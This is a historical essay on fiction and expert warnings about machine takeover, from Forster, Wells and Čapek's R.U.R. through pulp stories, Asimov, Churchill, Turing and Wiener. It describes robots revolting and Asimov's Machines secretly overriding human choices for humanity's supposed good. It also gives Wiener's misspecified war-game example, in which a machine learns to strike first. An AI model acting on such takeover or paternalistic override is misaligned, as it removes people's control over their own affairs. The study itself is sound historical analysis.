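E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" appeared in November 1909 in the Oxford and Cambridge Review, which had a small readership. In the story, people live alone in underground rooms, where a single worldwide Machine supplies food, air, medicine and conversation. They have grown physically feeble and begun to worship the Machine. A "mending apparatus" repairs the system until the apparatus breaks down. The Machine then fails, and the people who relied on it die.

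Forster's "The Machine Stops" describes how people come to depend on a machine. As each worker learns his own part of the Machine better, he understands his neighbour's part less, until nobody understands the whole. The Machine is "served with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Forster acknowledged Butler's influence and described the story as a reaction against one of H. G. Wells's early utopias. It reached a larger public when he reprinted it in a collection in 1928, and critics now regard it as a classic.

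Military readers may have ignored these stories, but showing this would require searching Hansard, The Times and the RUSI's journal for mentions of Eliot and Forster, as historians have done for Dorking. Where the stories were published suggests that military readers were less likely to see Forster's. Dorking appeared in Blackwood's, which was popular with men serving in the colonies, while Forster's story appeared in the Oxford and Cambridge Review, which probably had few subscribers among army officers.

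### Wells and weapons in human hands

H. G. Wells (1866–1946) wrote about new machines and about war, often in the same story. In "The Land Ironclads", which the Strand Magazine printed in December 1903, two unnamed armies face each other in trenches, one made up of townsmen and the other of tough countrymen who ride and shoot well. The townsmen's engineers drive huge armoured vehicles across the trenches and win the battle in a morning. Winston Churchill, who backed the development of tanks at the Admiralty in 1915, later wrote that Wells had already imagined nearly everything about them, but this recognition came only after trench warfare had created a need for tanks.

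In *The World Set Free* (1914), Wells drew on the chemist Frederick Soddy's account of radium to describe "atomic bombs" that aircraft drop on cities in a war in the 1950s and that go on exploding long afterwards. The surviving governments respond to the destruction by forming a world state. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the novel in 1932. The next year, in London, he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on a large scale, and in 1934 he applied for patents. He later explained that he wanted to keep the key patent secret because, having read Wells, he knew what it would mean. The War Office told him in 1935 that it saw no reason for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent the following year.

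Szilard's case shows that a story could change what somebody did about a weapon. But Szilard was a physicist, and the army department he approached did not share his alarm.

People do not lose control to the machines in either story. Wells's engineers drive their ironclads, and his airmen throw the bombs by hand. The nations in *The World Set Free* do lose control of events, but through war among themselves. That is not machine takeover under the definition used here, so the attention Wells received shows only that officials and scientists could take imaginary weapons seriously.

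Wells doubted that fiction was a good way to forecast. In *Anticipations* (1901) he complained that a story has to commit to one outcome and leaves no room to set out the reasoning. A few months later, in a lecture at the Royal Institution, he listed things that might destroy the human race, including a collision in space, a new disease, poison from a comet, new predatory animals and a wave of madness, but not machines.

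### A state enemy, a near date and a remedy

Strategists may have received the two kinds of story differently because they accepted fiction that named an enemy state, set the danger in the near future and gave them something to do about it. Invasion stories usually did all three. *Have academic studies of Victorian and Edwardian invasion literature significantly under represented the importance of Russia* (2020) sorts 135 works by enemy and finds only seven that leave the enemy unspecified. The choice of enemy partly followed diplomacy. From 1906 to 1914, Germany is the enemy 41 times, while France and Russia appear once each.

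The name of the enemy mattered less than one might conclude from these figures. Chesney never named his, and other writers changed enemies freely. Melby notes that in 1896 alone Britain fought the United States in one story, the United States and France in another, Russia and Turkey in a third, and France and Germany in a fourth. Harcourt and the officers could argue about Dorking because, unlike Eliot's piece, it involved things they could count. Any state that invaded Britain would need ships, harbours, men and time.

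Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, argued in the 1890s that modern firepower would make a great European war long, indecisive and ruinous for every government that fought it. The danger he described came from war itself and not from a particular enemy. British officers disputed his conclusions when he lectured at the RUSI in 1901, so they were willing to debate such a danger, provided that it concerned armies.

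Invasion writers liked near dates and often put them in their titles, as Le Queux did. The preference has lasted. In The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War*, David Benson, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, complains that much fiction about AI looks too far ahead and recommends stories about problems people will soon face. But a near date was not enough on its own, since Bierce set his story in the present and it gained nothing from that.

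The remedy probably mattered most. Chesney wanted a larger, better-trained army and a second arsenal inland, and a minister could buy both. Gladstone attacked the story because he understood that Chesney was asking for money. Forster offered no policy, and Butler's remedy, the destruction of every machine, would have disarmed any country that tried it alone. Chesney's remedy would also have enlarged the profession of the officers who praised him, and they may have paid attention as much for that reason as because they thought his warning sound.

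The explanation is also hard to test, because most invasion stories have an enemy, a near date and a remedy, while most of the handful of machine stories lack at least two of these. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show which feature drew attention. Wells's *The World Set Free* helps a little to separate the features, since it has a distant date and a remedy that no war ministry could carry out. Szilard still took notice of it and devised his own smaller remedy, secrecy.

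### How plausible the machines were

A simpler explanation is that the machine stories were much harder to believe, so an officer with a limited budget had good reason to prepare for a German invasion first. In 1871 the Prussian army had just defeated France, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it could cross the Channel. No engine in 1879 or 1909 could find its own fuel, repair itself or build another engine. Automatic machines existed, such as torpedoes that held a set depth, but each did one narrow job. The closest to Moxon's opponent was a chess automaton that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built in 1912. All it could do was win an endgame with a king and rook against a lone king.

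This is enough to explain why the War Office did not plan for the machines in the stories by Eliot, Grove and Bierce, such as locomotives that reproduce. The explanation does not require a theory about state enemies.

Military readers did not hold Chesney to a strict test of plausibility. His "fatal engines" went well beyond proven weapons, but Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and MP, told the Commons in 1877 that the loss of the fleet to such devices was "not very probable" but possible, and worth discussing. Professional judgment about future war was also not especially reliable. According to 1914-1918-online, military experts had trouble adapting after 1914 because the war did not match their expectations.

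Forster's story is a harder case, because people can depend on a machine that does not think. Edwardian Britain already relied on steamships for much of its food, and the government was worried enough to appoint a royal commission in 1903 on supplies of food and raw materials in wartime. Allen Clarke's novel *Starved into Surrender*, about a naval blockade, was published in 1904. The commissioners studied what would happen if an enemy cut the shipping routes, whereas Forster imagined a system that fails without an enemy because the people who live inside it have forgotten how to repair it.

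## Robots in plays, magazines and essays, 1920 to 1945

The Czech writer Karel Čapek (1890–1938) published *R.U.R.* in November 1920, and a Prague theatre staged it in January 1921. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers and ships them around the world. The play introduced the word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef, a painter. Dictionaries usually trace the word to *robota*, the labour that serfs owed their lords, but Bolton (2024), in *Prove You're Not a Robot*, thinks Josef may simply have wanted a Slavic word in place of the Latin *labor*. Grove and Bierce had already written about machines that turn on people, but their work attracted little notice. Čapek's play took the idea to London, New York and many other cities within three years.

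### What the robots are and why they revolt

The robots in the English stage version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) are made from a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry, and contain no metal or clockwork. A physiologist called old Rossum discovers the substance and tries to build a man from it to prove that God is unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, takes over the discovery and leaves out every human quality that does not help with work, such as the wish to play the piano. The factory mixes paste for a thousand robots at a time and spins their nerves and veins in a mill. The finished robots look like people, feel almost no pain, want nothing and wear out after about twenty years.

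The company sells robots for 150 dollars each, fully dressed, and each one replaces two and a half workmen for three-quarters of a cent an hour. Busman, the business manager, explains that any factory that does not buy robots will fail. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* had described the same pressure on manufacturers. Domin, the general manager, expects robots to make goods almost free, and his aim is for people to stop working and live only to perfect themselves.

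Ten years later his plan has gone wrong. American workers smashed the robots that had replaced them, and people armed the robots against the workers. Governments then bought robots as soldiers and fought more wars. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed over 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders. People have also stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies and manufacturers keep ordering more robots. Dr Gall, the head of research, says nobody has the courage to demand a halt because robots are too convenient.

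Domin's wife, Helena, had persuaded Gall to make some robots more human because she hoped they would then understand people and stop hating them. Gall secretly altered a few hundred and made them more irritable. One of them, Radius, tells her, "I want to be master over people." Robots at Le Havre then form an organisation, seize weapons, railways, ships and radio stations, and order robots everywhere to kill all human beings and go back to work.

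The characters in Čapek's *R.U.R.* disagree about what caused the robots' revolt. Gall blames his own experiment in altering robots and the European governments that taught robots to fight. Busman replies that there is only one altered robot for every million of the old kind, so the experiment hardly matters. He blames the number of robots, which was set by customers rather than managers. Alquist, the company's builder, blames everyone who made robots for profit or progress. Busman is too quick to excuse Gall, since a few hundred leaders may be enough when millions of robots follow orders and know how to shoot. But those leaders could have done little without the armies that governments had bought.

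The play contains all four routes to takeover. Governments delegate their fighting to robots, people come to depend on robot labour, the robots revolt, and at the end a robot couple seems ready to succeed the human race. If we classify the play by the step at which people first lose control, it belongs under revolt, because the robots obey orders, even orders to massacre civilians, until the rising at Le Havre.

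### The struggle over the formula

The robots are sterile, so only the factory can make more of them, and it needs old Rossum's manuscript, which Domin keeps in a strong-box. The managers in Čapek's play expect the robots' need for the manuscript to protect them, much as Butler had in his letter of 1863. Domin had planned to escape by gunboat with the manuscript and dictate terms to the robots within a month. After the robots surround the house, Busman proposes to trade the manuscript for safe passage and then shell the factory from the sea. Domin refuses to cheat, and he and his colleagues agree to an honest sale, although he fears it could enslave mankind.

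They find the strong-box empty. Helena had burned both copies of the formula that morning because she wanted the factory to close and children to be born again. The robots kill everyone in the house except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later eight million robots have died, and the machines produce only shapeless lumps. Radius offers Alquist the whole earth in return for the formula, but Alquist never learned it.

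Taylor and Dorin compare the manuscript to the robots' DNA. They found that, among the early writers they studied, only Čapek dealt at length with whether people could control how their machines reproduce. His answer is discouraging because the robots revolted without knowing that they could not make more robots, a fact the managers might have used as a threat to prevent the revolt. By the time Busman wanted to bargain, the managers had nothing left to offer.

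### Čapek's explanation and his audiences

In 1923 George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in London. Čapek answered his critics in the Saturday Review, and Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* quotes his complaint that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He explained that part of his subject was the comedy of science: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* also quotes him on the play's two inventors. He said that old Rossum represents the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century, and that young Rossum represents the modern scientist who cares only about production.

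The other part was what Čapek called the comedy of truth. According to a passage in *Karel Čapek Zitate*, on the quotation site Berühmte Zitate, one human truth in modern life often opposes another that is just as human. Domin is right that machines free people from drudgery, Alquist is right that work has a value of its own, and the robots are right to rebel. Čapek was describing a conflict between ideals in his own time and did not claim that anybody would build robots.

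Twelve years later he rejected the prediction that machines would take over. A new Moscow film about mechanical robots that trample the world provoked him to write a newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996). In it he refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people or rebel. He thought the idea either overrated machines or insulted life. His own robots were chemical, and he had meant them as a protest against the worship of machines.

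Many of the play's details can be read as references to labour and revolution. The robots' manifesto echoes the *Communist Manifesto*, robot workers, sailors and soldiers organise together as their Russian counterparts had in 1917, and a Central Committee governs after the victory. Czech audiences had lived through a general strike only weeks before the Prague premiere. But the surviving English-language press comment is only weak evidence that audiences understood the play this way. The Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) counted the New York production as part of a "Russian cult", apparently unaware that Čapek was Czech, and described the plot as the "Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". In London, The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) said the subtitle, "A Fantastic Melodrama", described the play well and warned that its satire could lead people to mistake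 it for a play of ideas.

The English text may have encouraged this response. Kinyon points out in *The Phenomenology of Robots* that the translator, Paul Selver, removed Damon, a robot leader she considers central to the play's philosophy. In the Czech original, Damon makes Alquist dissect him, hoping to recover the secret of robot life. The New York production opened on 9 October 1922. A publisher's note, reprinted in Blackbird's *Producer's Note* (2022), attributes the production's welcome to its novel idea and unusual treatment.

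### Takeover as a magazine plot

Hugo Gernsback, an immigrant from Luxembourg who published radio magazines in New York, launched Amazing Stories in April 1926. It was the first magazine in English to print only what he called "scientifiction". He filled the early issues largely with reprints of Wells, Jules Verne and Edgar Allan Poe. He promised readers instruction and prophecy, and the magazine's motto was "Extravagant Fiction Today – Cold Fact Tomorrow". Later competitors included Astounding Stories and Gernsback's own Wonder Stories, which he founded after he lost control of Amazing.

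Taylor and Dorin trace the idea of self-reproducing, self-improving machines through these magazines. Their first example is "Automata" by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, which appeared in 1929 in Weird Tales, a magazine better known for horror. Wright extended the accelerating progress of his day into the far future. His machines first learn to do without human servicing, then reproduce, and finally design their own offspring. He presented their takeover as the next stage of evolution, which people had brought on themselves while they stood "in silent adoration" around machines that made newspapers and needles.

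In "The Last Evolution" (Amazing Stories, 1932) by John W. Campbell, then a young physics student, machines also succeed humanity, but without rebelling. People and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a more intelligent machine to fight them, which then designs a better one. The last two humans console themselves that the machines will carry evolution on in "a better flesh", and the final machine defeats the invaders after everyone has died. Of the magazine stories discussed here, a strategist could most easily have connected this one with his own work, because a military emergency leads the defenders to hand over the design of weapons to machines.

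In "The Machine" (Astounding Stories, 1935), which Campbell published as Don A. Stuart, people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to keep making better versions of itself. Because it supplies everything they need, they lose their intelligence and manners and begin to worship it. The machine decides that it is doing harm and leaves the planet so that they can learn to look after themselves. Forster had told almost the same story of dependence, but in his version the Machine breaks down instead of choosing to leave.

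In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (Wonder Stories, 1933), two explorers find alien robots that have lived in caverns under the Earth for tens of thousands of years. The robots are amused that people think humans are in charge. "Machine gets fed and tended under that belief!" one of them says. They see no need to conquer anyone because they think machines already rule people. Manning turned Butler's claim that people already serve their machines into a joke against the explorers.

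By the late 1930s writers could begin a story after machines had taken over and expect readers to understand it. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), robots have outlived humankind but fail to build others before they corrode. Čapek's robots also fail to make more of themselves. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots visit Earth and are surprised to learn that people made them. Most of these stories take place in the distant future or involve visitors from space, so a war ministry could not use them to decide when to prepare or what to buy.

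### Asimov's answer

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) read the magazines as a boy in his father's New York sweet shops and grew tired of robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex". He later explained that he thought of robots as industrial products, which engineers would design with safeguards comparable to the handles on knives and the insulation on electrical wires.

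Asimov's safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first stated in full in "Runaround" (Astounding, March 1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov credited the wording to Campbell, then the editor of Astounding, but Campbell insisted he had found the laws in Asimov's stories.

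"Runaround" is about a failure of the laws. Two engineers on Mercury send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order casually, and the robot's makers have strengthened its instinct for self-preservation, so the laws requiring obedience and self-preservation balance and the robot runs in circles around the pool. One of the men stops it by walking into danger, which triggers the first law. Asimov had replaced the rebellious robot with one that follows its instructions exactly and still does not do what its owners want. In this story they can recover control, and the mistake is easy to explain.

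In "The Evitable Conflict" (Astounding, June 1950), four Machines run the world economy and humans can't recover control. Engineers used one artificial brain to design the next, through about ten stages, so no human can check the Machines' calculations. Small errors appear, such as surplus steel and a canal behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines expected the disobedience and allowed for it. Their opponents lose jobs and influence because of the errors. The Machines act this way because they have extended the first law of robotics to humanity as a whole and believe that humanity would suffer without them.

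Byerley is horrified that people have lost their say in their own future. Calvin answers that they never had one, because economic forces and the fortunes of war had always decided for them. The Machines, she adds, will at least prevent wars. Her argument resembles Butler's picture of contented domestic animals, but she means it seriously. By the definition used here, the story describes a machine takeover through dependence, which the safeguard itself causes. Asimov had shown that revolt was a poor assumption about machines, but not that people would remain in control.

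### Bernal and Churchill

J. D. Bernal (1901–1971), a British crystallographer and a Communist, wrote *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) as a serious forecast. He divided humanity's future struggles into those against the physical world, the weakness of the body, and its own desires and fears. For the first, he designed hollow globes about ten miles across, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people, that would repair themselves, build other globes and compete for sunlight. For the second, he expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. He called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and mechanical man the true continuation of evolution.

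Bernal thought scientists would create artificial life but keep it as an aid to human activity, and would let it evolve freely only in experiments. He did not expect separate machines to replace people, and in this he follows Butler's essay on machines as limbs. But he also thought humanity might split in two, with one branch turning mechanical and the other choosing a simpler life. The mechanised branch might leave for space and manage the Earth as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were in one. Those inhabitants would have lost control of their affairs to altered human beings rather than to machines.

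Winston Churchill, then out of government, discussed robots in *Fifty Years Hence*, an essay published in the Strand Magazine in December 1931 and reprinted by Teaching American History. Other magazines had already run versions of it that year, and Popular Mechanics printed it in March 1932, according to Mental Floss's *Winston Churchill's 1932 Predictions for 50 Years Hence*. The International Churchill Society (2013) considers Čapek's play the essay's main inspiration. That seems too strong, because Churchill gives the play only one paragraph of a long essay and writes more about energy.

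Churchill treated many of his predictions as curiosities. He foresaw people growing chicken breasts and wings without the chicken, and telephones with television that would let their owners join a conversation in a distant room. He calculated that nuclear energy from the water an ocean liner displaced could move Ireland into the middle of the Atlantic. He also considered that energy dangerous, because he expected it to produce explosives able to annihilate whole nations. Another danger he foresaw was tyrants able to prescribe even the wishes of their subjects.

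Churchill thought robots were dangerous because of who might own them. He thought it might be possible within fifty years to grow such beings "under glass", with their minds stunted so that they could tend a machine and have no other ambition. He wrote that Christian civilisation would forbid it, but that Soviet Russia might want a race with "no other ideas but to obey the Communist State". He had turned Čapek's story of a robot revolt into a warning about a hostile government whose robots would never disobey.

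Near the end, though, Churchill wrote that it would be better to stop material progress than to be "mastered by our own apparatus and the forces which it directs". The surrounding paragraph is about human character, which he said had not improved along with human power, and the remedy he proposed was more mercy, pity, peace and love. The line sounds like Butler only when read alone. Churchill's own argument also left little room for a halt, since he had begun by saying that modern production kept so many people alive that even a temporary check would be a calamity. He clearly described dependence there, but did not suggest that it took control away from people.

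Churchill also mentioned a recent book that followed fifteen or sixteen successive human races to the end of the solar system. This was almost certainly Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), in which one race builds giant artificial brains that enslave and later exterminate it. Churchill did not mention the brains and drew from the book only the lesson that material progress cannot comfort the soul.

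### Machines in the theory of war

While these writers imagined machines with purposes of their own, the British soldiers J. F. C. Fuller (1878–1966) and Basil Liddell Hart (1895–1970) were arguing that armies used too few machines. Fuller had been the chief staff officer of the Tank Corps in the First World War. Liddell Hart, a former infantry captain, became the best-known military journalist in Britain.

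In 1918 Fuller drew up the scheme later known as Plan 1919. Fast tanks would break through the German front and destroy the headquarters behind it, leaving the fighting troops confused and without orders. He compared this to shooting a man through the brain instead of letting him bleed to death from small wounds. In *Paris, or the Future of War* (1925), Liddell Hart argued that a nation should aim to break its enemy's will to resist with as little loss as possible, and he expected aircraft, gas and tanks to do this better than the massed infantry of 1916.

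Both men still saw war as a contest between human minds. In their view, engines replaced muscle and allowed fewer soldiers to do more, while commanders used the machines to impose their will on the enemy. Fuller thought harder than most of his contemporaries about how an army loses control, but in his plan this happens because the enemy has attacked its commanders. He had no reason to ask whether a tank might disobey an order, since every tank had a crew.

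Some weapons already operated without crews. The Royal Aircraft Establishment tested a pilotless flying bomb, the Larynx, in the late 1920s, and the Red Army used radio-controlled tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. When German V-1 flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944, newspapers called them robot bombs. Military men had also adopted Čapek's word "robot" for machines that did only what their makers had set them to do. A V-1 held its course with gyroscopes and dived after a small propeller had measured a set distance. Many V-1s missed their targets, and they had no way to choose new ones.

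### Whether the magazine label mattered

The idea of machine takeover had little standing even before Gernsback gave science fiction its name. Butler had called his own theory absurd in 1872, and Eliot's narrator had withdrawn his. Magazine publication probably lowered the idea's standing with officials further. Pulp magazines were cheap, had lurid covers and sold partly to boys, so a staff officer could not easily have cited one in a memorandum.

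Respectable publication did not help these predictions much either. *R.U.R.* was a success in the theatre, and Churchill was a former chancellor of the exchequer writing in popular general magazines. Bernal's book belonged to To-day and To-morrow, a series of short books about the future that also included Liddell Hart's *Paris* and a volume on transport by Fuller, so the two soldiers shared a publisher and some readers with Bernal. During the Second World War Bernal advised the British armed forces, studying the effects of bombing and the beaches of Normandy. Planners listened to him, but they wanted his help with problems they already had.

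Repeating the plot may have done more harm than the label. Even Asimov, an enthusiast who published in the same magazines, had come to regard the murderous robot as a cliché.

One incident suggests that officials could take a pulp story seriously when it resembled a weapon their own government was making. In March 1944 Astounding printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill that described an atomic bomb in some technical detail. American counter-intelligence officers feared a leak from the secret project to build one, so they visited Campbell, the magazine's editor, and questioned Cartmill. The army was also paying for an electronic computer, ENIAC, at the time, but it wanted the machine to calculate firing tables for artillery.

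## Scientists' warnings after 1945 and the replies

The US Army showed ENIAC to reporters in February 1946, and newspapers were soon calling such machines electronic brains. Until then, most of the people who had predicted a machine takeover were novelists, playwrights or essayists. After the war, mathematicians who had designed computers or worked out the theory behind them made the prediction themselves in radio talks, lectures and scientific journals. Other experts replied, and the two sides argued about what machines could do.

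### Turing's two radio talks

Alan Turing (1912–1954) knew more about the limits of computing than anyone who had made the prediction before him. In 1936 he described a universal machine, a single device that could carry out any calculation whose steps somebody could write down. He designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory after the war and moved to Manchester University in 1948.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. Turing gave it as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. The programme's regular panel included Max Newman, who ran the mathematics department at Manchester, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing thought people held this belief because the machines they knew repeated one job. He proposed a machine that would record everything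 it had said and done, index that record, and learn from a schoolmaster who had one key for pleasure and one for pain. Marshall had imagined a similar way of learning in his unpublished paper of about 1867.

Learning was also central to the "imitation game" that Turing had proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to play the game, and he expected its human-like mistakes to come from its education rather than from programmers' tricks.

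Turing's argument that machines would take over was only a few sentences long. He asked his listeners to assume that machines of this kind were possible. They would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits", so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". People should therefore expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, a novel he had loved as a teenager.

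The weak point in Turing's argument is the word "therefore", because greater intelligence does not automatically bring control. Clever people often work for less clever ones. Turing did not explain what the machines would want or how people would lose the ability to direct them. Butler's professor had at least argued that competition forces people to keep improving machines they may regret.

The BBC broadcast Turing's (1951) other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. In it he defended the view that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. This time he allowed that people might keep control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he said they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day surpass us. Nobody worries about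 that, he said, because pigs and rats have lived alongside people for so long without growing much more intelligent, but machines might improve far sooner.

Turing made several guesses about timing, but none gave defence planners a date to work with. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He expected machines to imitate people much earlier. In 1950 he guessed that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of conversation. In 1952 he said a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance if the questioner could ask anything.

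In 2004 Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages about machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff". Turing was certainly joking in part. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and assured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But Butler had called his own theory absurd in a private letter, and no such disclaimer by Turing is known. Turing had been defending the possibility of intelligent machines in reports, lectures and interviews since 1947.

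### How the press and his colleagues answered

The British argument about thinking machines had begun two years before the broadcasts. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, said in a London lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. The Times asked Turing for a reply. He said he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet.

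Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, then wrote to The Times to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. If Turing was right about the mind, Trethowan warned, people would have to guard against hostile machines as Butler's Erewhonians had. He also asked how far the country's rulers might come to share Turing's opinions. The British Medical Journal commented on the remark about sonnets that "probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". In the same issue Newman tried to calm the dispute by suggesting that researchers first ask whether machines could imitate anything that deserved the name of thought, beginning with mathematics.

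After Turing's broadcasts, the argument was still about whether machines could think. In January 1952 Jefferson, Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite joined him in a BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence. That year Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher, objected in *Can Machines Think* that people normally understand a machine to be something that "lacks consciousness, intelligence and will". He suggested reserving Čapek's word "robot" for devices that copy human activity without any inner life.

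Jefferson and Mays attacked Turing's first premise, that machines could think. If machines cannot think, they cannot outthink anybody, and there is no need to discuss what would happen afterwards. This was a reasonable reply to Turing, whose prediction depended on that premise, but it was much less useful against Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who thought a machine could be dangerous without matching human intelligence.

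### Dubarle's governing machine

Wiener (1894–1964) taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the war he worked on anti-aircraft guns, which have to fire at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Bynum describes in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision* how this work led Wiener and his colleagues to a science of feedback, which Wiener named cybernetics. Feedback is the process by which a system corrects its actions according to their results. In January 1947 The Atlantic published a letter in which he refused to give a copy of his wartime work to an engineer developing guided missiles. His refusal to help the armed forces made them less likely to ask for his advice.

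Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. On 28 December Le Monde printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher of science, who wondered whether the new machines might lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Dubarle treated politics and economics as games in the sense used by the mathematician John von Neumann, with players who have incomplete information about each other. A machine that collected enough data could calculate the likely results of each move. The state that owned it would become the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

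Dubarle found the idea of rational government attractive, but he feared a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the average happiness of the masses. He did not think a governing machine was close, because governments could not yet gather and process enough information and human behaviour was too unstable to predict reliably.

Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes his alternative, that such machines, "though helpless by themselves", could help one group of people control the rest. He added that politicians could do similar harm without any machine, through techniques of rule that ignored human possibility.

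By the definition used here, neither man was describing a machine takeover, because the rulers could still direct the machine. Wiener came closer elsewhere in the book, when he wrote that a machine that learns, like a genie, has no obligation to make the decisions its owner would have made.

### Wiener's learning machine

Ten years later Wiener had an example of a learning machine. In December 1959 he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and its journal *Science* printed a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He also rejected the conclusion many people had drawn from it, that Butler was wrong and a machine must always remain subject to its makers.

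His evidence was a learning program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces it would gain and how freely the remaining pieces could move. Its programmer fixes the weight of each factor in advance. The learning program also stopped from time to time to review earlier games, calculate which weights would have fitted the games that ended in victory, and adopt them. After ten to twenty hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the weights, so he could no longer say exactly why it made a particular move.

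Wiener thought that people could eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps not in time, because the machine could finish its task while they were still working out what it was doing. He compared people in this position to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

An off switch does not remove this difficulty. Wiener pointed out that control depends on information as well as power. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because they can't feel the position of their limbs. The operators of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch and not know when to use it. Wiener's argument answers Turing's idea of turning off the power better than Turing's own reply did.

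Wiener also thought machines would carry out their purpose too literally, as happens with the wish in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a man asks for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In his view, people who could not interfere with a machine once it had started had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His everyday example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

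The danger Wiener describes arises only when a machine is both fast and has the wrong purpose. If a slow machine has the wrong purpose, its owner can notice and correct it, and a fast machine with the right purpose does no harm. The bottle factory also shows that "fast" is relative. The bottles pile up faster than the owner gets his sales figures, even though nothing in the factory happens in a fraction of a second.

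Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He argued that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence does not go with complete obedience. He imagined clever Greek slaves dominating their duller Roman masters, and concluded that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". This comparison is weaker because Wiener had not shown that a checkers program had wishes of its own, as a Greek slave did. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, goes further than Wiener and writes that the dominance Butler imagined had become a reality. In his own paper, Wiener expected the brain to remain superior to the machine at some level, at least for a long time.

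### A war game with the wrong rules

Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn this from experience, since enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change too quickly for old lessons to apply. Their programmers would have to train them on war games, as armies already trained their staff officers. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

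Wiener gave no figures, but an invented game shows how this could happen. Suppose the enemy has 100 missile bases, and the rules give one point for each base destroyed and subtract nothing for cities lost. A surprise attack destroys 80 bases, and the enemy uses the other 20 to destroy ten of the attacker's cities. Attacking scores 80 and holding back scores zero, so a machine that has played thousands of games will learn to attack.

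The programmers might notice this and deduct five points for each city lost. The attack now scores 30 and is still the better choice. If they deduct ten points, it scores minus 20 and the machine does not attack. If they make the penalty so high that no military gain can outweigh the loss of a city, the machine may learn that the safest reply to any threat is to surrender. The machine follows its rules perfectly in every version. The programmers would have to state exactly how much destruction the country would accept and for what purpose, which governments avoid doing even in private.

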